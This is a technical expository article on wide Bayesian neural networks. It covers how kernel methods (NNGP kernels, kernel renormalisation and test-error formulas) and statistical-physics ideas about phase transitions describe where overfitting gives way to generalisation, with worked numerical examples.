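# Phase transitions between overfitting and generalisation in wide Bayesian neural networks, and how kernel analysis locates the boundary

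## Wide Bayesian networks, kernels and what a phase transition means

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training produces one fixed set of weights. It predicts the label of a new input by averaging the network's output over that distribution. When the network is very wide, this average comes close to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts a label by comparing the new input with every training input using a similarity function called the kernel. Kernel regression has closed-form solutions, so many questions that are intractable for a general network can be answered by calculation.

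One such question concerns generalisation, the ability to predict data outside the training set. Networks often have far more weights than training examples. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) point out in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* that such networks can fit even random noise and yet often generalise well, contrary to what classical statistics would predict. Whether a network generalises well depends on the amount of data, the noise and the regularisation (any pressure towards simpler fits). As these vary, the change from bad to good prediction can be gradual or abrupt. Physicists call certain abrupt changes phase transitions, a term they use more strictly than is usual in machine learning.

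### Prior, likelihood, posterior and temperature

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and an input x with d components:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

The hidden weights wᵢ feed unit i, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the readout weights aᵢ combine the units into one output. The prior is the distribution of the weights before any data arrive. The standard choice is independent zero-mean Gaussians, with variance σₕ²/d for each hidden weight and σₐ²/N for each readout weight. Dividing by d and N keeps the output at a moderate size as the network grows.

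The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels for given weights. Suppose that each label yⱼ equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance λ. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood, and the result is the posterior over all weights θ:

p(θ | data) ∝ exp[ −(1/2λ) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² − (N/2σₐ²) Σᵢ aᵢ² − (d/2σₕ²) Σᵢ |wᵢ|² ]

This has the form of the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system at a fixed temperature. Lower-energy states are more likely, and a higher temperature weakens this preference. There are two conventions for the temperature. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) sets it equal to λ and holds the prior fixed, so raising the temperature only reduces the influence of the training labels. In *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), the inverse temperature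 multiplies both the log prior and the log likelihood. The Bayesian posterior is then at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature to zero leaves only the most probable setting of the weights. A "zero-temperature" result can therefore mean either a posterior that fits the labels exactly or a point estimate, and the two behave differently. The first convention suits kernel calculations because it makes temperature and λ the same number.

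### Why a wide network becomes a Gaussian process

When the inputs are fixed and all the weights are drawn from the prior, the quantity w · x for each hidden unit is a sum of Gaussian variables and so is itself Gaussian. Its covariance between two inputs x and x′ is σₕ² x·x′/d. Different units have independent weights, so the output f(x) is a sum of N independent, identically distributed terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which makes f a Gaussian process in the limit.

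Its mean is zero, since the readout weights have mean zero. Its covariance follows by multiplying f(x) by f(x′) and averaging. The cross terms between different units vanish, and the N remaining terms, each carrying a factor σₐ²/N, are equal on average. What is left is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel:

K(x, x′) = σₐ² ⟨ φ(w·x) φ(w·x′) ⟩

The brackets denote an average over the random weights of one hidden unit. For any φ one can estimate it by drawing many such weights, and for some choices the integral has a closed form. With φ the error function erf, an S-shaped curve, and with σₐ² = σₕ² = 1 and inputs of squared length d, the formula that Ringel and colleagues give reduces to

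K(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin(2c/3), where c = x·x′/d

The kernel K is 0.465 for an input compared with itself (c = 1), 0.358 at c = 0.8, 0.216 at c = 0.5, and zero for perpendicular inputs. Deeper networks require repeating the calculation for each layer, using the previous layer's covariance as input.

Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, compare the two contributions that determine which kernel the posterior favours. The prior's penalty for changing the kernel grows in proportion to the width N, while the contribution of the labels grows with the number of training examples n. If N goes to infinity at fixed n, the prior dominates, so the hidden weights keep their prior distribution, the kernel depends only on the inputs, and only the readout weights learn. When n grows along with N, this argument fails and finite-width corrections are needed. Even in the infinite-width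 limit, the kernel is independent of the labels only in its typical behaviour. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) proves that, on the scale of exponentially rare fluctuations, the kernel favoured by the posterior differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the labels are not all zero.

### The posterior mean is kernel ridge regression

Let K now stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k₀ for the list of kernel values between a test input x₀ and the training inputs. The labels are outputs plus independent noise, so their covariance matrix is K + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Their covariance with the test output f(x₀) is k₀, because the noise has nothing to do with the test output. Labels and test output are jointly Gaussian, and the textbook rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others gives

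mean of f(x₀) = k₀ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y
variance of f(x₀) = K(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k₀

Kernel ridge regression reaches the same mean from a different starting point, with no probabilities in it. It looks for the function that minimises

(1/2λ) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + ½ ‖f‖²

where the norm ‖f‖ measures how hard f is to build from the kernel. The minimiser has the form f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ K(x, xⱼ). Inserting this turns the objective into (1/2λ)|Kc − y|² + ½ cᵀKc, and setting its gradient to zero gives c = (K + λI)⁻¹y, which is the formula above. The strength of regularisation in the one reading, the ridge, is the variance of the label noise in the other.

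The fit reproduces a fraction k/(k + λ) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k. It leaves components with eigenvalues much larger than the ridge λ almost unchanged and suppresses those with much smaller eigenvalues. As λ goes to zero, the fit passes through every label. The ridge represents an assumed noise variance, which Canatar and colleagues distinguish from the actual variance of the noise in the labels. Much of the overfitting discussed below comes from a mismatch between these two variances.

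For example, suppose the erf kernel above is used with two perpendicular training inputs, labelled +1 and −1, and a test input that has c = 0.8 with the first and c = 0.5 with the second. The matrix K is then 0.465 times the identity, and the predicted mean at the test input is (0.358 − 0.216)/(0.465 + λ). At λ = 0, this mean is 0.31 and the fit reproduces both labels exactly. At λ = 0.1, the mean shrinks to 0.25 and the fitted labels to ±0.82, while the posterior variance at the test input rises from 0.088 to 0.154.

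The posterior variance matters when comparing theory with experiment, because a boundary computed for the posterior mean may differ from the boundary for a single trained network. Helias and colleagues show that the expected squared error of one network drawn from the posterior is the squared error of the mean plus the posterior variance. In the example with λ = 0.1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so about one sampled network in four predicts the wrong sign even though the mean has the right one.

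### Sampling the posterior with noisy gradient descent

Nobody can write down the posterior over weights of a finite nonlinear network in closed form, but a modified form of training draws samples from it. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with weight decay (a steady pull of each weight towards zero) and a small Gaussian kick at every step:

θ(t + dt) = θ(t) − [∇L(θ) + γθ] dt + √(D dt) ξ

Here L = ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² is the loss over the full training set, γ is the weight decay, D is the noise strength, and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

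To see where this process settles, imagine a large cloud of networks spread through weight space with density p(θ), and write V = L + γ|θ|²/2. The gradient term carries the cloud downhill with a current −p∇V. The kicks spread it from dense regions to sparse ones with a current −(D/2)∇p. At equilibrium the two cancel at every point, which requires p ∝ exp(−2V/D). Comparing this with the posterior gives the translation that Helias and colleagues derive:

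λ = D/2, and prior variance of a weight = D/(2γ) = λ/γ

The two layers have different priors, so the readout needs a decay rate of λN/σₐ² and the hidden layer needs one of λd/σₕ². With N = 1,000, d = 100, σₐ² = σₕ² = 1 and a ridge of λ = 0.1, this gives D = 0.2, a readout decay of 100 and a hidden decay of 10.

Raising D while holding γ fixed both increases the ridge and widens the prior, so varying only the noise requires raising the decay rates in proportion. If the code divides L by n, the effective ridge becomes nD/2, and increasing the data size also strengthens the regularisation. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) prints the noise term with a prefactor of 2σ, but its stated weight variance of σ²/γ requires √2 σ.

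All this assumes that the process has reached equilibrium. Ringel and colleagues point out that it may not, because networks may drift slowly through the large region of near-zero loss and some parts of weight space may be reachable only through narrow passages. But they report good support for equilibration in practice, at least for quantities such as the outputs, if training uses the whole dataset at each step and a low learning rate. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent instead gets its noise from random batches of data. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, describe Langevin noise as a naive approximation to it, so the equivalence with the posterior does not automatically extend to standard training.

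### Phase transitions in one free-energy picture

A posterior over thousands of weights is too large to inspect directly, so physicists track a single summary of it, called the order parameter and written here as m. In a teacher-student setting, where one network (the teacher) produces the labels and another (the student) learns from them, m might be the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's.

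In a system of size S, the total posterior probability of all weight settings that share a value of m typically behaves like exp(−S F(m)), where F is the free energy density. F combines energy, meaning misfit to the labels and distance from the prior's centre, with entropy, meaning how many weight settings produce that m. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) sketches the argument that a very large system occupies only the states of least free energy, because any excess in F is multiplied by S and makes a state exponentially improbable.

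A polynomial from *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) contains most of the vocabulary. With a control parameter g and m ≥ 0, let

F(m) = g m²/2 − m³ + m⁴/4

For g above 2.25, the only minimum is at m = 0, where the student has learned nothing from the teacher. Just below 2.25, a second minimum appears near m = 1.5, higher than the first. At g = 2 the two minima, at m = 0 and m = 2, are equally deep. Below g = 2 the second is lower, but the first remains a local minimum until g reaches 0.

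The change at g = 2 is a first-order transition, in which the lowest minimum switches from one solution to another and the order parameter jumps from 0 to 2. A local minimum that is not the lowest is a metastable state, and the values of g at which it appears or disappears, here 0 and 2.25, are spinodal points. At g = 2 a barrier of height 0.25 separates the minima, so for S = 100 the probability density at the top of the barrier is e⁻²⁵, about 10⁻¹¹, of that in either well. A Langevin sampler that starts in the metastable well may therefore stay there for the whole experiment, and the observed jump then occurs somewhere between g = 2 and a spinodal point, depending on the starting weights.

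Removing the cubic term gives F(m) = g m²/2 + m⁴/4 and a second-order transition. The minimum stays at zero for positive g and moves away continuously as √(−g) for negative g, with a kink at g = 0. A crossover has no singularity. For example, if F(m) = (m − tanh 10g)²/2, the minimum changes rapidly near g = 0, but increasing S only reduces the fluctuations around the curve without making it steeper.

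That difference explains the role of the large-size limit. In the first-order example, the average order parameter near the transition is approximately 2/(1 + exp[2S(g − 2)]), which is smooth for every finite S. The middle 80% of its change occurs over a range of g about 2.2/S wide, which is 0.022 for S = 100 and 0.00022 for S = 10,000. The slope becomes a step only in the limit. *Statistical physics of inference* gives the general reason, which is that the free energy of a finite system is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and is therefore always smooth. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) adds that the argument rests on widely applicable assumptions and is not a rigorous theorem. For neural networks, "size" may mean n, N, d or several of them growing in fixed proportion, so a claim of a transition is incomplete until it specifies which.

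The change from one competing solution to another can be gradual. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) defines a transition in sample size n as a crossing of two local free energies, each approximately nℓ + q log n plus a constant, where ℓ is the loss per example and q measures the complexity of the solution. Suppose a simple solution has ℓ = 0.10 and q = 2, a complex one has ℓ = 0.05 and q = 5, and the constants are equal. The complex solution becomes more probable near n = 352, but its posterior probability takes roughly a hundred examples to rise from 10% to 90%. The formula is reliable only for large n.

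A first-order transition can also look gradual for a reason specific to networks. Rubin and colleagues assign an order parameter to each hidden unit, with the input dimension d in the role of S. Past the transition, some units are in the teacher-aligned minimum and others are in the uninformed one. The proportion in each minimum changes as data accumulate, so an average over units moves smoothly even though each unit has only distinct states available.

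### Overfitting, memorisation and poor generalisation

Helias and colleagues describe the usual test for overfitting as good performance on the training set and bad performance on the test set. Several different failures produce this pattern. Under a stricter definition, a network overfits if the way it fits the training labels gives a higher test error than a more strongly regularised fit to the same data would.

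An example with a single eigenvector of the kernel matrix shows how overfitting differs from poor generalisation. The eigenvalue is 1, the true signal along the eigenvector has size 1, and the label noise has variance 0.25. A ridge fit with penalty λ keeps a fraction ρ = 1/(1 + λ) of both signal and noise, so its expected squared error is (1 − ρ)² + 0.25ρ². With no ridge the error is 0.25. It falls to its minimum of 0.20 at λ = 0.25, the true noise variance, so the ridgeless fit overfits. At λ = 4 the error is 0.65 because the fit is regularised too much, so it generalises poorly without overfitting.

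Memorisation means reproducing the training labels without learning the rule behind them. An extreme case is a kernel that is zero between any two different inputs. Without a ridge, it reproduces every training label exactly and predicts zero everywhere else. This look-up table does not generalise at all, but it does not overfit in the strict sense, because no ridge would improve its predictions on new inputs. Conversely, a model can fit noisy labels exactly with little loss of accuracy on other inputs.

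If the prior and the assumed noise both match the process that generated the data, the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any predictor. Stronger regularisation then cannot improve it on average, so overfitting in the strict sense requires a mismatch, such as a ridge below the true noise variance. Canatar and colleagues created this mismatch with a Gaussian kernel on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a ridge of 0.01 and label noise of variance 0.5. Test error rose to a peak and then fell as the training set grew. The peak came entirely from the variance of the fit across training sets, and they show that stronger regularisation reduces such peaks.

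Entropy offers some protection against overfitting even when the ridge is small. Ringel and colleagues argue that functions which match the training data but behave erratically elsewhere occupy a tiny volume of weight space, so a sampler rarely finds them. They add that this protection depends on the kernel's eigenvalues being widely spread, and that kernels with many equal eigenvalues can overfit badly.

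### The control parameters

Four quantities move a network between these regimes, and each has a place in both the kernel formula and the training procedure.

| Control parameter | Role in the kernel formula | Setting in Langevin training |
|---|---|---|
| Data size n | Number of rows in K | Size of the training set, with the loss summed over examples |
| Width N | Absent in the NNGP limit; returns through the load α = n/N | Number of hidden units; readout decay grows with N |
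| Ridge λ | Added to the diagonal of K | D = 2λ, with both decay rates proportional to λ |
| Prior variances σₐ² and σₕ² | σₐ² multiplies K; σₕ² changes its shape | Decay rates λN/σₐ² and λd/σₕ² |

These parameters are not all independent. Multiplying σₐ² and λ by the same factor leaves the posterior mean unchanged, so in the NNGP limit only their ratio can affect where the mean starts to generalise. The hidden-layer variance σₕ² changes the shape of the kernel. When it is small, the erf units are nearly linear and the kernel approaches (4/π) σₐ²σₕ² x·x′/d, the kernel of linear regression. In that limit, the posterior mean cannot fully learn a target with a cubic component, whatever the value of the ridge.

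## Choosing the right kernel approximation for a given width and data size

A real network has one width and one training set, so several infinite limits could describe it. The best choice depends on how the number of training examples n compares with the width N and with the number of weights, and on how large the prior makes the readout weights. For example, a network with input dimension d = 784 and N = 1,000 has 785,000 weights. With 20 training examples, the NNGP kernel is usually a good approximation. With 1,000 examples, the kernel needs a correction, and with several hundred thousand, a kernel can describe only part of what the network does.

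### Four limits and their kernels

In the fixed-data limit, N grows while n stays constant, and the NNGP kernel stays fixed.

In the proportional limit, n and N grow together at a constant load α = n/N, and the labels matter as much as the prior. For a fully connected network with one output, predictions in this limit use the NNGP kernel multiplied by a single number.

The mean-field limit gives the readout weights a prior variance of σₐ²/N² instead of σₐ²/N, so the output of a random network shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the hidden units must change to fit labels of ordinary size. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the ridge must also shrink as 1/N, because otherwise the narrower prior would outweigh the labels. The influence of the labels then grows in proportion to N even when n is fixed, and the kernel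 adapts to the task.

The large-deviation result in *Beyond NNGP* applies to this scaling with n fixed. For a network with one hidden layer, the favoured kernel κ minimises I(κ) + ½ yᵀ(κ + I)⁻¹y, where I(κ) is the penalty per hidden unit for departing from the prior's typical kernel and the I in brackets is the identity matrix. In a test with 128 ReLU units and six training points, the sampled outputs were close to the predicted value, with mean 1.936 and standard deviation 0.187. Under the standard scaling, the mean was 1.879 and the standard deviation 1.977. Most of the difference in spread comes from the scaling, which divides the standard deviation by about √128 ≈ 11. The means differ by only 3%, even though the test input was chosen to make the discrepancy large.

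Finally, n can grow in proportion to the number of weights. Hidden units can then specialise, each aligning with a particular feature of the underlying rule. The NNGP kernel cannot represent this specialisation. In *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024) note a related effect that their kernel theory cannot capture. When n is of order Nd, fully connected networks can develop localised weights resembling the filters of a convolutional network.

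| Limit | Condition | Kernel | Consequence for computing a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | N grows, n constant | NNGP kernel K | Use K and the ridge λ directly |
| Proportional | n and N grow, α constant | QK for one output, with Q a number | Use K with the ridge λ/Q |
| Mean-field | Readout variance σₐ²/N², ridge proportional to 1/N | Depends on inputs and labels | Solve for kernel and predictions together |
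| Data matching weights | n proportional to the number of weights | Covers part of the behaviour | Add order parameters for specialisation |

### How proportional data rescale the kernel

Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky derived the rescaling for deep linear networks in 2021 by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. In *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022), Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues extended it to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

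First, hold the hidden weights fixed. The readout weights are Gaussian, so the outputs at the n training inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariance

K_E = (σₐ²/N) Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

where φᵢ lists the activations of hidden unit i on the training inputs. This empirical kernel varies from one draw of the hidden weights to another, and its average is K.

Second, for any fixed list t of n coefficients, tᵀK_E t is an average of N independent terms σₐ²(t·φᵢ)². If each t·φᵢ is Gaussian with mean zero, this average equals Q tᵀKt, where Q is a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom, divided by N. Q has mean 1 and variance 2/N, and its distribution does not depend on t. The prior over outputs is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes with kernels QK.

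Third, condition on the labels. For large N, the prior density of Q is proportional to exp[−(N/2)(Q − ln Q)]. Multiplying it by the probability density of the labels under the kernel QK and ridge λ gives a posterior density for Q proportional to exp[−N S(Q)/2], with

S(Q) = Q − ln Q + (1/N) ln det(QK + λI) + (1/N) yᵀ(QK + λI)⁻¹y

The function S is the effective action. Its first two terms come from the prior and together are minimized at Q = 1. The other two sum contributions from n directions and divide by N, so they vanish if N grows at fixed n, leaving the NNGP kernel. At a fixed load, they move the minimum, and the posterior concentrates around the new value of Q as N grows.

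With no ridge, setting the derivative of S to zero gives

Q² + (α − 1)Q − αs = 0, where s = yᵀK⁻¹y/n

and the positive solution is

Q = ½ [1 − α + √((α − 1)² + 4αs)]

For example, with the earlier erf kernel and n perpendicular inputs labelled +1 or −1, K is 0.465 times the identity and s = 1/0.465 = 2.15. The solution is Q = 1.10 at a load of 0.1, 1.32 at 0.5 and 1.47 at 1.

Replacing K by QK in the regression formulas changes the predictions at a test input x₀ to

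mean = k₀ᵀ (K + (λ/Q) I)⁻¹ y
variance = Q [K(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + (λ/Q) I)⁻¹ k₀]

For the posterior mean, finite width has the same effect as changing the ridge from λ to λ/Q. In the example with a load of 1 and λ = 0.1, minimising S numerically gives Q = 1.33 and an effective ridge of 0.075. A boundary that a fixed-kernel calculation places at a ridge of 0.075 would therefore appear in this network at λ = 0.1.

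The Gaussian assumption in the second step is the main approximation. Pacelli and colleagues justify it with the Breuer–Major theorem, a central limit theorem for nonlinear functions of correlated Gaussian variables, which requires that the training inputs not be too strongly correlated. For random Gaussian inputs and activations such as erf or ReLU, the theorem justifies the assumption only for n up to about √d. They think this limit is too pessimistic, because direct calculations for a linear and a quadratic activation work with n proportional to d. The zero-ridge formula also assumes that the network can fit every label, so it should fail when n is much larger than N.

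### Testing whether greater width helps

Without a ridge, Q cancels from the posterior mean and multiplies the posterior variance. The expected squared error of a sampled network is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so width affects this error only through Q.

The number s has a simple meaning. If one could multiply K by any constant, the constant that makes the observed labels most probable would be s. Q always lies between 1 and s, and moves from 1 towards s as the load increases. A finite network thus partly corrects a prior whose outputs are too large or too small for the labels, and this gives the test:

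- If s < 1, the prior outputs are too large. Narrower networks have smaller Q and lower error, so greater width raises the test error.
- If s > 1, the prior outputs are too small. Narrower networks have larger Q and higher error, so greater width lowers the test error.

Pacelli and colleagues checked this with Langevin sampling on two tasks, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST and cars from planes in CIFAR-10. Test error rose or fell steadily with width, in the direction predicted from s. They also ran ReLU networks of several depths with n = 100 and a load of 0.1. The finite networks beat the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers, the only cases with s below 1. With their prior, the eigenvalues of the ReLU kernel shrink as depth increases, so s grows rapidly.

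The test compares widths under a given prior but doesn't show which prior to choose. Because s is inversely proportional to σₐ², quadrupling σₐ² in the worked example lowers s from 2.15 to 0.54 and reverses the test's conclusion about width. At a load of 1, it also doubles the posterior variance, which is proportional to σₐ²√s. An infinitely wide network with readout variance σₐ²Q would make the same predictions as the finite one, so careful tuning of the prior can achieve any gain that reducing the width would. Baglioni and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in ordinary training. With tuned settings, the infinite-width prediction was competitive with one-hidden-layer networks trained with the Adam optimiser, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 at a load of about 15.

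Label noise alone can push s above 1, because K⁻¹ magnifies label components along directions with small eigenvalues. For example, a squared component of 0.01 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 adds 10 to yᵀK⁻¹y. With a positive ridge λ, the corresponding comparison is between yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹K(K + λI)⁻¹y and the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹. If the first is larger and S has a single minimum, Q exceeds 1. However, this no longer determines whether width helps, because Q now changes the mean as well as the variance.

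### Why the rescaling is smooth

The two roots of the equation for Q have product −αs, so exactly one is positive. The quantity under the square root is positive for every α > 0 and s > 0. The solution therefore varies smoothly with load and has no competing minimum.

When s is small, Q falls almost in a straight line as the load α rises, then bends and levels off near α = 1. For s = 0.01, Q is 0.51 at α = 0.5, 0.10 at α = 1 and 0.03 at α = 1.5. The bend is a crossover, not a transition, because it does not sharpen as n and N increase at fixed α and s. A true kink would require s = 0, where all the labels are zero.

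With a positive ridge, S is no longer guaranteed to have a single minimum. Suppose 2N directions have eigenvalue 10,000λ and no label component, while another N have eigenvalue 10λ and a squared label component of 11.1λ each. S then has two almost equally deep minima, near Q = 0.0001 and Q = 0.31, and a small change in the labels switches which one is lower. These data are contrived, and their load of 3 is high enough that the approximation may be poor. But S depends on a single variable, so plotting it is an easy way to check for a second minimum.

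### Several outputs and convolutional networks

In an infinitely wide network, the outputs behave like separate networks. At finite width, their shared hidden units make them correlated. Baglioni and colleagues (2024) describe these correlations with a matrix Q that has one row and one column per output. The covariance between output a at x and output b at x′ becomes Q_ab K(x, x′), so the kernel changes shape as well as size.

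Without a ridge, minimising their effective action gives a matrix version of the earlier equation:

Q² + (α − 1)Q − αM = 0, where M_ab = yₐᵀK⁻¹y_b/n

Q and M have the same eigenvectors, and the single-output formula gives each eigenvalue of Q from the matching eigenvalue of M. For example, if M has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, its eigenvalues are 1 for the sum of the two outputs and 2 for their difference. At a load of 1, the eigenvalues of Q are 1 and 1.41, and its off-diagonal entry is −0.21. With a positive ridge, finding the optimal Q requires minimising the full action. Each eigenvector of Q then has its own effective ridge, λ divided by the eigenvalue, so different combinations of outputs can cross a boundary at different values of λ.

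The off-diagonal entries of Q also predict how much the readout weights of different outputs overlap, which can be measured directly. In the 2024 experiments, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with n = 1,000, these overlaps were very small at a load of 0.1. At a load of 1, the readout weights for cars, ships and trucks had pairwise overlaps of about −0.1, on a scale where the infinite-width matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Negative overlaps help separate classes that produce similar hidden activity.

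In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, the matrix weights pairs of image regions and does not cancel from the posterior mean, even without a ridge. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) sampled two such networks trained to tell pullovers from coats, with n = 500. Reducing the number of channels, which play the role of width, lowered the training error and raised the test error. This resembles overfitting, but showing that it meets the strict definition would require comparing different ridges.

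### Deeper networks and the Wishart ansatz

The derivation for one hidden layer does not carry over directly to deeper networks, because each layer's kernel depends on the random kernel below it. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) handle this dependence with an approximation they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz. A Wishart matrix is a sum of terms gᵢgᵢᵀ, where the gᵢ are independent Gaussian vectors. In a deep linear network, each layer's empirical kernel has exactly this form, given the layer below. The ansatz assumes that in a nonlinear network, each layer's fluctuations affect the final kernel as if they were Wishart.

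Each of the L hidden layers then contributes a factor q, and K becomes the NNGP kernel of the whole network. With equal widths and no ridge, minimising the effective action gives the same factor for every layer:

qᴸ (q − 1 + α) = αs, and Q = qᴸ

There is again only one positive solution, so the rescaling remains smooth at any depth. For small loads, Q ≈ 1 + Lα(s − 1), so depth multiplies the effect of the load. Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, found the same combination, Ln/N, by expanding in powers of 1/N for networks with nearly linear activations and n < d. For some data, their correction also reweights inputs according to the data covariance, which a single factor cannot reproduce.

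The large-deviation part of the 2026 theory describes how improbable the required values of q are under the prior. The probability falls roughly as exp[−N(q − 1 − ln q)/2]. In the earlier example with a load of 1, the required value is q = 1.47. For N = 200, this is more than four standard deviations from the prior mean, and the exponential factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. A Gaussian with the same variance would give 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the approximation has to be accurate in the tails. Simulations at a load of 1 matched the predicted tails well for erf networks with three and five layers, but less well for ReLU networks.

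The researchers then sampled posteriors of networks with 200 units per layer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and random Gaussian data. The rescaled kernel accounted for 95% of the finite-width effect on test error for erf networks and 97% for ReLU networks, by a mean-square measure. Its accuracy gradually declined with depth on Gaussian data at a load of 2.5.

The rescaled kernel also predicted test error under mean-field scaling, in a network with four hidden layers and n = 1,000. This is surprising because the empirical kernel of the last hidden layer had developed a clear block for each class, while the rescaled kernel had none. However, the empirical kernel describes the hidden activity, while the rescaled kernel describes the distribution of outputs. In deep linear networks, rescaling the output kernel is equivalent to adding a term proportional to yyᵀ to the hidden-layer kernels. Most of the improvement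 from mean-field scaling came from lower posterior variance, and the mean changed little. The researchers do not rule out larger changes in the mean on other tasks.

### An abrupt change that the rescaled kernel misses

In the same 2026 experiments, the training and test errors of ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 dropped suddenly once the depth reached six layers, at a load of 2.5 and a ridge of 0.01. The drop became more pronounced as n and N increased at a fixed load, as it would in a phase transition. Both the NNGP and the rescaled kernel predicted a smooth curve, and no smooth rescaling explains the drop.

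The samplers first settled on a plateau where the errors matched the rescaled kernel's predictions, then moved to the lower values. For some algorithms the plateau lasted millions of updates. Four sampling methods gave consistent results, so this behaviour is unlikely to be an artefact of one algorithm. It suggests that there is a metastable state, which the rescaled kernel describes correctly, and a more probable state that it does not describe. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) observed moves only from the plateau to the lower state and know of no mechanism that explains them. In deep networks at high load, agreement between a kernel prediction and a sampler that appears to have converged is therefore weak evidence that the kernel describes the true posterior.

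### When finite networks leave the infinite-width prediction

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) studied this question early on in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, using gradient descent instead of posterior sampling. They trained ReLU networks of depth 3 to fit polynomials of inputs on a sphere, and compared the results with the neural tangent kernel, which describes infinitely wide networks trained in this way. For each setting, they trained 400 networks by combining 20 training sets with 20 random initialisations. They defined the onset of finite-width behaviour as the training set size n at which half the test error came from differences between initialisations. Averaging many networks removes this part of the error.

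The onset grew roughly as √N, so it came much earlier than n = N. This is because the infinite-width error on this task falls as 1/n², while the variance due to finite width is of order 1/N, and the two become equal when n is proportional to √N. Quadrupling the width therefore only doubles the amount of data for which the infinite-width theory remains accurate. The exponent depends on the task. If the error fell as 1/n, the onset would be proportional to N.

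Scaling down the network's output, which makes the hidden layers learn more, delayed the onset. Over an intermediate range of n, these networks outperformed the infinite-width kernel, but they too fell behind it with enough data.

In the 2026 sampling experiments on Bayesian networks, which held the width at 200, the NNGP prediction became less accurate as n increased, even for shallow networks. For small corrections, the formula for Q gives Q − 1 as about Lα(s − 1), so the NNGP kernel is adequate when Ln|s − 1| is much smaller than N. If s stays roughly constant as data accumulate, deviations from the NNGP prediction begin at n proportional to N. But s can grow in proportion to n when noisy labels have components along directions with very small eigenvalues, and deviations then begin at n proportional to √N.

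The load alone is therefore not enough to choose an approximation. With one hidden layer, N = 1,000 and n = 100, a dataset with s = 2.15 gives Q = 1.10, and the NNGP kernel without a ridge underestimates the posterior variance by about 9%. At the same width and data size, a dataset with s = 20 gives Q = 1.93, and the same kernel underestimates the variance by almost half.

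## Computing the boundary for a fixed kernel

Once the kernel is fixed, the training set is the only source of randomness in the posterior mean. Canatar and colleagues averaged over training sets to derive a formula for the test error E, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free target. The formula's inputs are the kernel, the target, the noise variance σ², the ridge λ and the number of examples n. For a wide network with one output, the kernel is the NNGP kernel, and λ/Q replaces λ in the proportional limit.

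### From the kernel to the test error

The calculation has four steps.

1. Decompose the kernel as K(x, x′) = Σₖ ηₖ ψₖ(x) ψₖ(x′). The eigenfunctions ψₖ have mean square 1 over the input distribution and are orthogonal to each other. With a sample of P inputs, the eigenvalues ηₖ are approximately those of the P × P kernel matrix divided by P.
2. Expand the target as f*(x) = Σₖ bₖ ψₖ(x), where bₖ is the average of f*(x)ψₖ(x) over inputs.
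3. Solve κ = λ + Σₖ κηₖ/(κ + nηₖ) for the effective ridge κ. When λ is positive there is exactly one positive solution. It lies between λ and λ + Σₖ ηₖ, so bisection finds it.
4. Compute B = Σₖ κ²bₖ²/(κ + nηₖ)² and Γ = Σₖ nηₖ²/(κ + nηₖ)². The test error is then

E = (B + Γσ²)/(1 − Γ)

A heuristic argument explains each term. Under the prior, the coefficient of ψₖ has variance ηₖ. Each training label measures that coefficient with an error that comes from label noise and the remaining uncertainty about the other coefficients. Under the posterior, this error has variance equal to the effective ridge κ = λ + v, where λ is the assumed noise variance and v is the posterior variance of the output averaged over inputs. Combining n such measurements with the prior reduces the coefficient's variance to κηₖ/(κ + nηₖ). Summed over k, these variances must equal v, which gives the equation in step 3.

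The posterior mean recovers a fraction nηₖ/(κ + nηₖ) of each coefficient on average. The squares of the missing parts add up to B, the squared bias. The actual disturbance in each measurement consists of the true noise and the true error, so its variance is σ² + E, whatever the posterior assumes. After averaging over n examples and shrinking, this disturbance contributes Γ(σ² + E) to the error. So E = B + Γ(σ² + E), and solving for E gives the formula. Γ measures how strongly errors in some coefficients feed back as noise when estimating the others.

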